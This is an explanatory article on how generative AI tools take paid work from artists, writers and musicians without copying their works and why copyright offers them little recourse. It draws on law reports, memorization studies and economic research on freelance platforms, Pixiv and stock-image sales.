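# How generative AI takes work from artists, writers and musicians, and why property law does not count the loss

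## How artists can lose work without any work being copied

Generative AI displaces illustrators, writers, musicians and other creators when they lose paid work or income because buyers use a generative tool, or something made with one, where they would otherwise have paid a person. These tools produce text, images, music or video on request, after their developers have trained them on very large numbers of existing works. Much of the public argument about them is about copying, both whether developers may use books, pictures and songs without permission and what should happen when a tool reproduces one. But displacement can happen even when a tool's output copies nothing, and copyright, the main property right that creators hold in their works, then gives them few grounds for a legal claim.

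### How the generators work

A generative model is a mathematical function containing billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which start out random. Training runs existing works through the model and adjusts the weights a little each time, so that the model's predictions come closer to what the works contain. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) gives the example of a sentence from *Pride and Prejudice* that opens "There are few people in England". Given "There are few", a text model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could follow. The training program then adjusts the weights to make the real next word, "people", slightly more probable after that phrase. It does the same at every position in the sentence and across an enormous number of other documents. When a user later asks for a story, the model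 picks a probable next token, adds it to the text, and repeats.

Many image generators work by diffusion. Developers add random noise to captioned pictures and train the model to predict the noise so that the program can subtract it. After training on enough pictures, the model can start with pure noise and a caption and remove noise step by step until an image is left. The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains the process in plain terms. Most music generators predict short units of compressed sound in sequence, much as a text model predicts words, apply diffusion to compressed audio, or combine the two methods. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (Modrzejewski, Kurkowska and Herremans, 2026) describes both methods.

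The advocacy group Public Knowledge told the Copyright Office that the image generator Stable Diffusion has 4 gigabytes of weights and was trained on around 80,000 gigabytes of images, so the model cannot store all of them. But a model can store some images, which researchers call memorization, and this is more likely when a work appears many times in the training data. For example, one image model, given the name "Ann Graham Lotz", produced a near-identical copy of a portrait from its training data.

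*LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) measured how often language models copy their training data when no one is trying to make them do so. The researchers used three models with public training data, so they could check every output against all of it. When the prompt was an ordinary sentence, at most 3 outputs in 10,000 were passages of 50 tokens or more that appeared in full in the training data. When the prompt was the opening of an actual training document, the figure rose to between 14 and 52 in 10,000. With no prompt at all, the models often copied as much as they did when given those openings, but most of the copied text was licences, computer code and templates. Commercial chatbots may behave differently. *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (Aerni, Rando and colleagues, 2024)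 tested several that are now old. About 2.5% of their texts contained a run of 100 characters that already existed online, and about 0.01% contained a run of 1,000. The chatbots' creative writing overlapped with existing text much less than their explanatory writing did, but still more than comparable human writing.

Evidence on images and music is thinner. *Beyond Pairwise Comparisons* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) found that generated art, taken as a body, differs statistically from human art. That would be surprising if generators were only replaying stored pictures, but a test on whole collections cannot rule out single copies. *FPAN* (2025), which presents a method for reducing copying in image generators, scores replication by the most similar 5% of outputs, because most images may be nowhere near a copy while a few come very close. For music, *YuE* (2025) compared 1,200 samples from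 a song generator with the training songs used as prompts, and even the closest pairs were less alike than cover versions are to their originals. The developers were testing their own system, however, and Modrzejewski and colleagues note that reporting across the field remains limited. Still, a typical request for a typical picture, story or tune seems to produce something that does not copy any particular work.

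### A magazine and ten illustrators

Suppose a magazine buys 50 small illustrations a year from ten illustrators at £200 each. It spends £10,000, an average of £1,000 per illustrator. Then the art editor starts making 30 of the year's pictures with an image generator and commissions the other 20. The illustrators lose £6,000 in total, an average of £600 each, even though none of the generated pictures resembles anything they have drawn.

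The same average loss can be distributed very differently. The editor might cut all ten illustrators from five pictures to two, or keep four at five pictures each and drop the other six, who would each lose £1,000. In both cases the illustrators lose 30 pictures in total, but nobody can say which of them would have drawn any particular one.

People tend to confuse three different grievances in a case like this. One is about copying during training. If the developer downloaded the illustrators' portfolios, it made copies, and the Copyright Office concluded that downloading, converting and storing works for training all involve the owner's right of reproduction. Whether the law excuses the copying depends, in the United States, on fair use, a defence that permits some unlicensed copying. Anyone who owns a copied picture has this grievance, whether or not they ever drew for the magazine. An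 illustrator whose portfolio the developer never copied does not have it, even though they lose the same £600.

Infringing output is a separate problem. Users have obtained near-exact film stills and recognisable cartoon characters from image generators, and the owners of the originals can object to those images. The magazine's case involves no such images.

The illustrators would lose demand even if the developer had paid for a licence to every training picture and installed a filter that blocked every near-copy. The magazine could still fill 30 spaces without paying £200 for each, and the illustrators would still be £6,000 short. The Copyright Office gives a similar example from publishing, that if thousands of AI-generated romance novels go on sale, readers will probably buy fewer human-written ones, even if none of the new books copies a sentence. A generated work only has to be good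 enough for the purpose. Mukherjee and Chang cite an experiment in which people correctly told AI-generated art from human art about 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Courts can also separate these grievances. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's summary of *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, a 2025 case that thirteen authors brought over a text model, the judge dealt separately with the copying of their books, with output that reproduced almost none of their text, and with "indirect substitution" by competing works that do not infringe copyright.

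### What copyright protects

Copyright protects a particular expression, such as a specific sequence of words, a drawing or a recording, but not the ideas, facts, methods or concepts it conveys. In the UK government's example, a second journalist may report the same facts as a news article but may not copy its wording. Section 102(b) of the US Copyright Act draws the same distinction.

An illustrator who draws a fox for a magazine owns the copyright in that drawing, including the fox's pose and the way she rendered it. Her copyright does not cover foxes as a subject, ink and wash as a technique, or the genre of small funny animals in magazine margins.

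Whether copyright protects an artist's style is disputed. In *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 1* (2024), the U.S. Copyright Office took the position that copyright does not protect style as a separate element of a work, partly because style is so hard to define apart from the works that show it. A picture requested "in the style of" an artist can still infringe if it reproduces protected parts of a specific work. Other laws, such as those against passing off one person's goods as another's, may help when an imitation misleads buyers. The Office also advised against including style in the new federal right it was proposing against digital replicas of people. The common claim that "style is not protected" slightly overstates the law. In *Copyrighting Style*, Buccafusco (2025) reports that the federal courts that have considered the question are equally split, and argues that style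 is partly idea and partly expression.

A legal right to their styles would do little to help the ten illustrators, because the editor needed a small picture of a teapot for an article about tea and could get one without naming or imitating anybody.

Copyright also does not protect work that a customer might commission in the future. It covers works that exist, and the 30 lost commissions produced none. The illustrators had no contract for those commissions, only a reasonable expectation of them, and since at least 1410 the common law has declined to treat business lost to a competitor as a legal injury.

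### How the losses and gains arrive

The magazine's 30 missing orders are cancelled commissions, the simplest kind of loss and a common complaint. Jiang, Taylor and Agnew (2026), in *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace*, surveyed 378 verified professionals. Of these, 90% felt that generative AI had reduced their opportunities for income, and 54% said it had reduced their income. The researchers recruited largely through the first author's social network and told people the survey was about effects on the workplace, so the percentages are probably too high, as the researchers acknowledge.

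Fees can fall even for artists who keep their commissions. If the editor, who now has an alternative, offers £150 for each of the remaining 20 pictures, the group loses another £1,000. Deadlines can tighten too, and a third of the artists in the survey by Jiang and colleagues reported shorter expected turnaround times. Mostafizur Rahman, a designer quoted in *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026), a study of 30 platform freelancers in Bangladesh, said that a logo that used to take three to five days now takes AI at most 15 minutes. Clients who know this will push for lower fees and faster delivery.

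Some work remains, but it is reduced to correcting generated images. If the magazine pays an illustrator £40 to repair the hands and lettering in each of its 30 generated pictures, that replaces £1,200 of the lost £6,000, and the work is duller. One 3D artist told Jiang and colleagues that clients had supplied generated images as the starting point for a commission.

People who sell finished work to the public face a different risk, because they depend on being found. When many new items appear, each one is harder to find, and on streaming services each musician's share of the money can also shrink. In a comment to the Copyright Office, an anonymous artist reported that on one day in November 2023 the top Google result for the painter Kelly McKernan was an AI imitation of McKernan's style. Some artists in the survey also now spend time recording themselves at work, so that if people suspect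 a machine did it, they can prove otherwise.

Generative AI also brings gains. The magazine saves £6,000, less the cost of the generator and the editor's time, and may spend the money on reporting or on a lower cover price. A village theatre that could never afford £200 for a poster can now have one, and no illustrator loses a commission. A count of generated pictures will therefore overstate displacement, possibly by a lot. One illustrator also told Jiang and colleagues that the spread of AI art had brought in more buyers who cared about handmade work.

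Creators also use these tools, often while losing work to them. Of the 30 freelancers in *Using the Tool That Replaces You*, 21 used generative AI, 16 said it was replacing tasks, jobs or demand for people like them, and 13 were in both groups. Mehedi Hasan Limon, who runs a digital marketing agency, described finishing work much faster than before. Freelancers who work faster earn more only if they get new orders to fill the time they save. If the ten illustrators all learned to work twice as fast and competition pushed the fee down to £100, they would keep all 50 commissions, but their joint income from the magazine would halve.

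Creators could also gain from being paid for training data, though this may not bring back lost commissions. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (2026) presents an economic model in which creators who receive a share of the revenue from AI-generated content can end up better off as AI improves, even while they sell less of their own work. The payment shifts demand further towards AI-generated content. This result is theoretical, and it weakens if users need a lot of prompting to get what they want. The overall balance of gains and losses is unsettled. In the impact assessment *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), UK government officials wrote that AI can both compete with creators and make them more productive, and described their evidence as substantially uncertain.

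### Telling displacement from a slump

Magazines also cut back when advertising falls. If the art editor never uses a generator but prints 20 pictures instead of 50, the illustrators lose £6,000, or £600 each on average, just as they did in the first case. The difference is that in the first case the magazine still runs 50 pictures. The most direct evidence of displacement is therefore that buyers keep getting the work while paying fewer people to make it.

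Researchers seldom have buyers' records, so they usually estimate the loss using difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in a less affected group over the same period. Suppose the magazine's commissions for illustrations fall by 60%, while its commissions for photographs of live events, which require a photographer to be there, fall by 20%. If both would have changed by the same percentage without the generator, a general slump accounts for 10 of the 30 lost pictures and the generator accounts for 20, or £4,000 of the £6,000.

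The estimate depends on that assumption. Researchers can check whether the two kinds of work moved together before the tool existed, but not whether they would have continued to do so without it. The tool may also affect the comparison group. Illustrators who lose commissions may take up event photography and drive down earnings there, which would make the generator's effect look smaller than it is. If magazines were already dropping illustration in favour of video, the estimate would be too large.

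Timing and exposure can help distinguish displacement by AI from a general slump. Displacement should begin when a usable tool appears and deepen when a better one does, whereas a slump need not follow those releases. Displacement should also be worst in the occupations with the highest exposure, a score for how many of an occupation's tasks a generative model can do. If demand fell sharply for spot illustrations, less for book covers and not at all for murals, it would be hard to attribute the fall to the advertising market.

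Surveys of artists cannot show on their own that generative AI caused a loss of work. The study by Jiang and colleagues has no comparison group, and artists usually know that an order didn't come but not why. Artists can, however, report first-hand when a client brings a generated picture and asks for a tidier version, which would appear in a table of earnings only as a smaller invoice.

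## Freelance writers and designers on online job platforms after ChatGPT

Researchers usually lack buyers' records, but online job platforms such as Upwork, Fiverr and Freelancer.com keep something close to them. A client posts a job, such as a logo or an 800-word blog post, with a budget and a list of skills. Freelancers bid, and the client picks one or none. Because most jobs are short, a change in what clients want can show up within weeks, while a company with staff writers might take years to adjust. The image generators DALL-E 2, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion reached the public during 2022 and ChatGPT followed on 30 November, so economists can look for a fall in demand around precise dates.

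### Why a 30% relative fall is not a 30% fall

Most of these economists use difference-in-differences, so their headline numbers measure the decline in one kind of work relative to another. Suppose a platform carries 1,000 writing jobs and 1,000 data-entry jobs a month before a chatbot arrives, and 560 writing jobs and 800 data-entry jobs a month afterwards. If writing had shrunk at the same rate as data entry, there would now be 800 writing jobs. The actual number is 30% lower, so a researcher would report a 30% fall relative to data entry, even though the number of writing jobs has fallen by 44%.

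The same relative fall can go with very different absolute changes:

| Data-entry jobs, before and after | Writing jobs, before and after | Change in writing jobs | Change relative to data entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 → 800 | 1,000 → 560 | −44% | −30% |
| 1,000 → 1,000 | 1,000 → 700 | −30% | −30% |
| 1,000 → 1,500 | 1,000 → 1,050 | +5% | −30% |

In the bottom row, writers have slightly more work than before, but without the chatbot they would have had 450 more jobs a month. The absolute change shows how much freelancers' work changed, and the relative change estimates the chatbot's effect on it.

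With many kinds of job, countries and weeks, researchers make the comparison with a regression, usually on the logarithm of the number of posts:

log(posts) = β × (affected job, after the release) + a constant for each kind of job in each country + a constant for each week + error

The first set of constants accounts for permanent differences between types of job, such as programming having more work than audio. The weekly constants account for changes that affect all jobs at once, including holidays and general slumps. β is the extra change in the affected jobs after the release, once these are accounted for. Subtracting logarithms is equivalent to dividing the original numbers, so *e* raised to the power β gives the change as a ratio. In the example, β is −0.357 and *e*^−0.357 is 0.70, a relative fall of 30%.

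### Missing job posts

Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2024), in *Who Is AI Replacing?*, ran this regression on about 1.2 million fixed-price job posts from a large, unnamed platform, covering July 2021 to July 2023. They grouped the posts by the skills clients tend to request together, and used data entry, audio services and video services, which they call manual-intensive, as the comparison group. In the eight months after ChatGPT's release, writing posts fell by 30% relative to that group, software and web development by 21%, and engineering by 10%. In the year after the first image generator became public, graphic design posts fell by 18% and 3D modelling by 16%, or 17% for the two together. Most of the fall in image work happened before ChatGPT came out.

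Posts for the comparison jobs fell too, as in the top row of the table. Judging by the average log counts in Demirci and colleagues' paper, writing posts in a typical country and week fell by roughly 39% outright, and graphic design posts by roughly 30%.

The evidence for a fall is stronger for writing jobs than for image jobs. Three alternative estimation methods gave relative falls of between 21% and 32% for writing and between 10% and 16% for images, and one of them found almost no fall in 3D modelling. The main regression also gives every country equal weight, however few jobs its clients post. Pooling the posts from all countries, using the paper's reported shares of each kind of job, still gives a fall of about 29% for writing relative to the comparison jobs, but only about 1% for images. *AI-Driven Transformation of Digital Platform Work*, a 2026 paper on freelancing in Kenya, describes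 earlier research on Upwork that found falls in text and coding jobs but no such effect for images.

The fall in job posts may also overstate the loss of paid work, because clients on the platform that Demirci and colleagues studied may award as few as a quarter of the jobs they post. If the posts that vanished came mostly from clients who were only browsing, freelancers lost less than 30% of their work. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI*, measured transaction value instead and still estimated a drop of 31.5%, with about $2,030 a month instead of the roughly $2,964 expected without generative AI.

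They also found that demand fell immediately while freelancers left gradually, so more people competed for each job. Demirci and colleagues likewise found that bids per post rose by about 9% in the affected categories relative to the comparison jobs.

### Smaller losses for each freelancer

*The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2024) uses the work histories of about 80,000 Upwork freelancers from January 2022 to April 2023. It compares those who offered writing, editing and proofreading with those in less affected occupations. Relative to that group, the writers and editors started 2% fewer jobs a month and earned 5.2% less after ChatGPT's release. By the same comparison, designers, image editors and artists started 2.1% fewer jobs a month and earned 5.2% less after DALL-E 2 came out in April 2022.

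Freelancers in the text sample earned an average of about $180 a month on the platform, so 5% is only about $9. But that average includes the roughly 82% of the sample who started no job in any one month. Writers' and editors' chance of starting a job fell by 1.2 percentage points, which Hui and colleagues put at about a tenth of the usual rate. The earnings estimate is less certain than the one for jobs. When the researchers dropped their control variables, it shrank to 3.5% and they could no longer distinguish it statistically from zero.

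The 30% fall in posts and the 2% fall in jobs per freelancer are compatible, but 2% is a poor guide to how much writing work disappeared. The figures probably differ in part because Hui and colleagues could see only profiles that were still active in April 2023. Suppose ten writers share 100 jobs, the number of jobs falls to 70, and four writers close their accounts. The remaining six now average almost 12 jobs each, up from 10, and a study of those six would find no loss. Hui and colleagues also had only five months of data after ChatGPT's release, and their comparison group included occupations that ChatGPT may have hurt a little, which makes the writers' relative loss look smaller.

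### Winners and losers

Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues (2025), in *Winners and losers of generative AI*, divided more than 3 million job posts from January 2021 to September 2023 into 116 groups of skills. They then used their own judgement and a language model to sort the groups by what ChatGPT could do at its release. In 12 groups, mostly writing and translation, a client with no expertise could use a language model to get work of similar quality. In 59 groups, the client still needed an expert, but the expert could work at least twice as fast. The researchers treated the remaining 45 groups as unaffected.

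Job posts in the 12 substitutable groups fell by 7%, or by 25% relative to the unaffected groups, which grew over the same period. Some kinds of writing had much larger relative falls, including 59% for "About Us" pages and 52% for property descriptions and other real-estate writing. Translation between western European languages fell by 23%. Demand for AI chatbot development nearly tripled and demand for machine-learning programming rose by 24%, but few of the people who wrote "About Us" pages are likely to have moved into that work.

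The fall was concentrated in jobs that clients expected to take three weeks or less, where it was about 25%. For jobs of 18 weeks or more, it was about 6% and statistically indistinguishable from zero. This may be because clients use a chatbot for a self-contained piece of text but still want a person for work that involves interviews, repeated revision or knowledge of the business.

Teutloff and colleagues classed graphic design and illustration as unaffected because the first version of ChatGPT could not make pictures, so they can say very little about illustrators. Image generators were already on the market by then, however. If those generators were cutting demand for illustration, the comparison group grew less than it otherwise would have, and the true loss to writers was larger than 25%.

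Experience did little to protect freelancers. In the substitutable groups, posts for novices fell by about 17%, posts for intermediate freelancers by 24% and posts for veterans by 26%, though these differences are small compared with the uncertainty in each estimate. Hui and colleagues tested six signs of quality or experience, including past earnings, hourly rate and Upwork's "Top Rated" badge. None of them reduced the loss, and several were associated with a larger one. Perhaps weaker freelancers used the tools to catch up, while the best-paid kept charging prices that clients no longer saw a reason to pay.

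News coverage may have made top freelancers' greater losses sound much larger than they are. In INFORMS's press release *Generative AI Is Upending Freelance Work* (2025), Hui says that each 1% of extra past earnings goes with a further 0.5% drop in job opportunities, and the paper contains a similar sentence. But the paper measures both quantities on a roughly logarithmic scale. On that scale, a writer with ten times the past earnings of another would lose about 1% more jobs and 4% more income. Hui and colleagues call the evidence that top freelancers suffered more "suggestive".

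### Other explanations for the fall

The comparison jobs control for any general drop in demand for remote freelancers after the pandemic. Teutloff and colleagues also found that work AI could replace lost ground on a platform where total demand was growing.

A slump that hit writing harder than other work is more difficult to rule out. Companies short of money might stop buying blog posts but keep paying for data entry. Demirci and colleagues found that demand for the affected and comparison jobs had moved together before the tools were released, and they found no effect when they tested other release dates. They left social media marketing and search engine optimisation out of the main analysis because demand for both was following a different trend before ChatGPT. Clients often buy that work alongside web copy, so a marketing slump could account for some of the loss.

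The estimated loss also depends on the comparison group. Video work did much better than data entry on the platform that Demirci and colleagues studied, and it may have been growing in popularity for reasons unrelated to AI. Their averages imply that writing fell by about 22% and graphic design by about 10% relative to data entry alone. But AI can also do some data entry, so these figures may be too low.

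*The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Yiu and others in which the more exposed freelancers moved away from their old fields and bid for higher-value contracts. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025), which reviews this literature, adds that some workers withdrew from the platform. Such moves can distort a study of freelancers. Hui and colleagues knew each person's occupation only as of April 2023, so a copywriter who had by then relabelled herself as a virtual assistant would count as unaffected. Counts of job posts avoid this problem because clients write the posts.

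Clients might also have taken their writing work elsewhere, for example by hiring a favourite freelancer directly, which none of the platform studies can detect. Hui and colleagues cite earlier evidence that few people work on several platforms at once and that online and offline hiring are poor substitutes for each other. Teutloff and colleagues report that traffic to their platform stayed roughly constant around ChatGPT's release. Neither finding rules out that clients who buy writing left unnoticed, but their departure would have had to begin just as ChatGPT appeared and to be largest for short, simple texts.

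### Whether the falls lasted

All of these studies end within a year of ChatGPT's release. Hui and colleagues wrote in *Is generative AI a job killer?*, a Brookings summary of their study, that the losses were still growing when their data ended.

The best later figures come from Chin and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and Upwork. Between the first half of 2023 and the first half of 2025, content-writing posts on Upwork fell more than twice as fast as posts overall. Over the following year, content writing's share of all posts fell from about 1.8% to about 1.3%. Art and illustration fell from 1.24% to 1.10%, while graphic, editorial and presentation design barely changed, at about 10.5%. These shares have no comparison group, so they cannot show that AI caused the changes, but they give no sign that writing has recovered.

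Chin and colleagues emphasise the work that grew. Video and animation gained 1.4 percentage points in a year to reach 10% of posts by the first half of 2026, and the researchers see a continuing role for freelancers who deliver finished creative work. They also compared 63 categories of work by how heavily people use ChatGPT for them. In 43 categories, heavy use went with a shrinking share of posts, or light use with a growing one, as one would expect if people were replacing freelancers with ChatGPT. The other 20 did not fit this pattern.

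OpenAI sells the tool and Upwork earns money from freelance contracts, so both would prefer to show that AI is moving work around rather than destroying it. The decline in content writing is more believable because it comes from them. The growth in video deserves more caution, partly because a growing share of a shrinking market may not mean more jobs.

Freelance platforms are also a small and unusually flexible part of the labour market. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025), a review of the wider evidence, compares the platform losses with Danish data in which the effects of AI on employment were smaller than 1%.

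### Using the tool that clients could use instead

Many freelancers responded by starting to use the tools themselves, including most of the 30 Bangladeshis interviewed for *Using the Tool That Replaces You*. The interviews took place between May and August 2025, and most of the participants were students.

Eleven of the 16 people who said AI was replacing freelance work thought it would mainly hurt other people. Some named beginners or people with outdated skills, while others named simple tasks or a different trade. The agency owner Mehedi Hasan Limon said that AI would replace "those who cannot do anything". There is little support for his claim in the platform data, where demand fell about as much for experienced freelancers as for novices.

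Several participants said prices had fallen. Sajjad Hossain said that freelancers he knew once had an unwritten rule against designing a logo for less than five dollars, but that people now charged one, two or three. He blamed inexperienced newcomers first, then AI and template services such as Canva. Israt Jahan, who works in search engine optimisation and social media marketing, said clients had offered her less, saying they could do the job with AI. Clients could use this threat to lower their offers without actually using AI.

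The study's author, Naim Bin Hasan, calls this an "adoption bind". Each freelancer has good reason to use AI, because those who refuse will be slower than their rivals. But once everyone uses it, clients learn how little time the work takes and pay less. The idea is plausible but untested. Only three of the 30 described price pressure directly, and nobody said that their own use of AI had lowered their prices.

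It also seems to conflict with Demirci and colleagues, who found that clients' maximum budgets rose by about 6% in the affected categories relative to the comparison jobs. But that average covers only the jobs that clients still posted. If the cheapest jobs disappear first, the average budget rises even when nobody pays more for the same work. The interviews also took place two years later, when clients had more experience of what the tools could do.

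### From writing to correcting

Many freelancers also learn their trade through low-paid work. Rajpal (2026) argues in *From Producing to Validating* that AI is deskilling them as well as taking their jobs. In interviews for a study still in progress, freelancers said that clients now generate routine material themselves, notice that it reads like machine output, and hire a person to fix it for less than they once paid for original work. A copywriter hired to do this spends her time fixing a chatbot's errors and gets little practice at writing. Employers might train their staff, but freelancers build most of their skills on paid jobs. If the models improve until clients no longer need the corrections, she loses that income too and has few new skills to sell.

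Rajpal's main precedent is translation. As machine translation improved, much of a translator's work became "post-editing", or correcting a machine's draft. Buyers pay less for this than for translating from scratch, even though finding the mistakes in a fluent sentence can take more care.

Some evidence points against a general decline in skill. Chin and colleagues found that fixed budgets were about 52% higher for posts that involved AI, including posts for correcting its output, than for other posts in the same line of work and month. On hourly contracts, the posted rates were almost the same but freelancers worked about 41% more hours, so clients seem to be buying bigger projects. One of the Bangladeshi developers said that clients often build 60 to 70% of a program with AI, get stuck, and need a fairly senior person to finish it. However, the largest group of tasks in the AI-related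 posts was building chatbots and machine-learning models, while AI-generated written content was losing share, so these averages are weak evidence about copywriters who are paid to tidy drafts.

Rajpal's argument is a prediction, and nobody has yet followed freelancers long enough to measure whether their skills decline. Translators also had, when post-editing spread, professional associations that published guidance on rates, and freelancers on the platforms have nothing comparable.

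## Illustrators on Pixiv and sellers of stock images

Data from job platforms show clients posting fewer jobs, but not what they used instead. Image sites list human and AI-generated pictures in the same search results, so researchers can count both. Economists have studied two such sites in detail. One is Pixiv, a Japanese site where anyone can view anime and manga art for free. The other is a large stock-image marketplace, where businesses and publishers pay to use ready-made pictures.

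### Pixiv and the launch of NovelAI

Pixiv opened in 2007 and had more than 100 million registered users by 2024. Its illustrators post free pictures to attract an audience, and then sell subscriptions to extra work, take paid requests or sell printed books.

In *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, Kim, Jin and Lee (2026) studied Pixiv before and after 3 October 2022, when the subscription service NovelAI launched an image generator. Other generators were already available, but NovelAI was unusually good at anime and manga art and cost as little as $10 a month. In November 2022, about 22% of new illustrations on Pixiv were AI-generated, compared with 4% of new comics.

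Comics had fewer AI images because the generator changes small details each time, even when the user repeats the same prompt. This hardly matters in a single picture, but a comic character needs the same hair and clothes in every panel. Kim and colleagues therefore used comic artists as the less affected group in a difference-in-differences comparison. Their data cover about 10.5 million posts from April 2021 to March 2023 by roughly 675,000 illustrators and 60,000 comic artists who had posted before the launch.

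Pixiv requires people to label AI-generated posts and runs software to catch those who don't. Kim and colleagues counted a creator as an AI adopter if more than half of their posts after the launch carried this label. Only 0.49% of the illustrators and 0.27% of the comic artists met that test, so the results are almost entirely about people who did not switch to AI. But someone who generated a rough sketch and drew over it would count as a non-adopter, so actual use was probably higher.

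Illustrators who joined after the launch posted almost 90% of all AI-generated content. Those who mainly used AI uploaded about 15 posts a month on average, compared with 1.6 for the established illustrators.

### Fewer uploads

After the launch, established illustrators' uploads fell by 10.1% relative to those of comic artists. For an average illustrator, that is about one fewer picture every six months. The fall was largest, at about 15%, among the most active 1%, who had typically posted more than 12 pictures a month. The less active half uploaded about 7% more, perhaps because some used AI to help with their drawings.

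The 10% figure leaves out illustrators who stopped posting altogether, because Kim and colleagues stopped counting each creator after their last post. The figure may also overstate illustrators' loss relative to comic artists, if comic artists stayed busier than usual after fairs returned. In August 2022 the Comic Market, a fair for self-published work, held its first summer event since the pandemic, and Kim and colleagues think comic artists may have posted more to advertise for it.

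This matters most for the illustrators who were trying to earn money. Kim and colleagues classed creators as commercial if most of their earlier posts linked to a site where they sold work or subscriptions. Commercial illustrators' uploads fell by 14.3% relative to commercial comic artists', while other illustrators' fell by 9.4% relative to other comic artists'. But the paper's estimates imply that commercial comic artists' uploads rose by about 12% relative to other comic artists', and commercial illustrators' rose by about 6% relative to other illustrators'. Commercial illustrators' larger loss relative to comic artists therefore comes from the rise among commercial comic artists. Illustrators might have shared in that rise if NovelAI had not appeared, or it might have been specific to comics.

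Wei (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of AI Generated Content on Social Media*, studied 15.2 million Pixiv posts and found that creators with older accounts stayed about as active as before. The study had no comparison group, so this finding is compatible with a 10% relative fall if illustrators would otherwise have posted more.

### Less attention for each picture

Kim and colleagues used uploads to measure what illustrators did and bookmarks to measure how viewers responded. Bookmarking a picture on Pixiv saves it to the viewer's own collection. Pixiv records the time of each bookmark, so the researchers could count how many new ones a post received each month, even if the post was years old.

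After the launch, new bookmarks per illustration fell by 28.5% to 32.4% relative to comics. Illustrations and comics had already diverged somewhat in the two months before the launch, which Kim and colleagues attribute mainly to the Comic Market, so the exact size of the fall is uncertain.

In Wei's figures, the lost attention appears to have gone to AI-generated pictures. Between October 2022 and May 2023, weekly uploads to Pixiv rose from about 130,000 to 200,000, but views and comments did not rise to match. By April 2023, AI-generated pictures were receiving 32% of the bookmarks on new work. If the total number of bookmarks stayed the same, human work lost about a third of them, which is close to the fall that Kim and colleagues estimated.

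Such a loss is spread across many illustrators. Suppose 100 illustrators each have ten pictures of the same character on Pixiv, and viewers add 10,000 bookmarks a month, spread evenly over the pictures, so each illustrator gets 100. Newcomers then upload 500 generated pictures of the character. If viewers spread the same 10,000 bookmarks evenly over all 1,500 pictures, each illustrator gets about 67.

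If an illustrator has lost a third of her bookmarks, no single generated picture accounts for much of the loss. Removing any one of the 500 would regain her only about 0.04 bookmarks a month, or one every two years, because the other 499 would remain and she would share the benefit with the 99 other illustrators. Real viewers do not spread their attention this evenly, but the result is similar whenever many pictures compete for a limited number of viewers. Authors suing AI developers in the United States have made a related argument about books, known as market dilution.

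### The series with the most AI images

If competition from AI images caused these falls, they should be larger where there were more AI images. Most art on Pixiv is fan art, so Kim and colleagues could test this by comparing 56 popular series and franchises, along with original work. For each, they divided the monthly number of AI illustrations after the launch by the monthly number of illustrations before it. The ratio was highest for the video game *Genshin Impact* and close to zero for the manga *Jujutsu Kaisen*.

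Bookmarks fell much further in the series with more AI images. Based on the trend across series, having one AI image for every two earlier illustrations went with about 45% fewer bookmarks per picture than having none. Uploads also fell further in these series, but only by about 7% for the same difference, and the evidence is weaker. If there were no real relationship, chance alone would produce a pattern at least this strong 7 to 8% of the time.

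Some illustrators also seem to have moved away from subjects that were common in AI images. Kim and colleagues looked at the 15% of illustrators whose usual tags, such as "black hair" or "school uniform", were most common on AI images. Before the launch, about 20% of these illustrators' tags were among those that later appeared most often on AI images. That share fell by about two percentage points after the launch. Illustrators who worked mainly on the most affected series also began to draw characters from slightly more series. Part of this change may have happened anyway, since people selected for an unusual habit often become more typical later.

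### Withheld work

Some artists withheld pictures because they objected to AI companies training on them, so fewer uploads do not always mean that artists are losing an audience. Lin (2024), in *Hiding From Generative AI*, studied DeviantArt, an art site that launched its own image generator in November 2022 and included its members' pictures in the training data by default. The site reversed this default after two days, but many artists had already stopped posting or closed their accounts.

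Digital artists who did not use AI went on to post 21% fewer pictures on DeviantArt, relative to artists who made physical objects such as jewellery and dolls. Lin also tracked 1,467 artists who posted on both DeviantArt and Instagram. Their uploads to DeviantArt fell by about 24%, but those to Instagram did not clearly change, so they were probably making as much art as before and showing less of it on DeviantArt.

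Lin found no clear fall in views per picture either, although the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a fall of a fifth. Research by Huang, Fu and Ghose, summarised in NYU Stern's *When Adding is Subtracting*, also suggests that artists react to a site's policy. Creators became less active on a platform that introduced an AI image tool and more active on another that banned AI art.

Protest could also explain some of the missing uploads on Pixiv. It doesn't explain the missing bookmarks well, because viewers add those. Bookmarks per picture might still fall if artists held back their best work, but Lin found no sign of this on DeviantArt.

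None of these studies measured income. An illustrator with 30% fewer bookmarks might lose 30% of her subscribers, or none if the missing bookmarks came from people who would never have paid. She might also earn money on other sites that the researchers could not see.

### A marketplace that let AI images in

Sales of stock images are a closer measure of artists' income. *Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) studies an unnamed marketplace with almost half a billion images and videos. Buyers pay a monthly subscription for a set number of images, and the artist receives 33% of the net price of each image used. On a $30 plan for ten images, the artist receives about $1 per image. Every image costs the same, so sellers of AI images cannot undercut other sellers.

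In December 2022 the marketplace announced that it would accept AI-generated images if sellers labelled them, and the policy took effect six months later. It continued to ban AI-generated images of real brands, mainly because of copyright concerns. Goldberg and Lam collected about 3.3 million images under 1,841 search terms and compared ordinary terms, such as "tennis ball", with brand names, such as Starbucks.

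Goldberg (2026) gave revised estimates in *Generative AI & Creative Goods*. Relative to the brand-name searches, the number of new images rose by 136% and total sales by 82%. Sales of human-made images fell by 28%, the number of new human-made images by 15%, and the number of artists uploading them by 29%. If human sellers had lost sales only because they uploaded less, their sales would have fallen by about 15%. The larger fall suggests buyers were choosing AI images instead.

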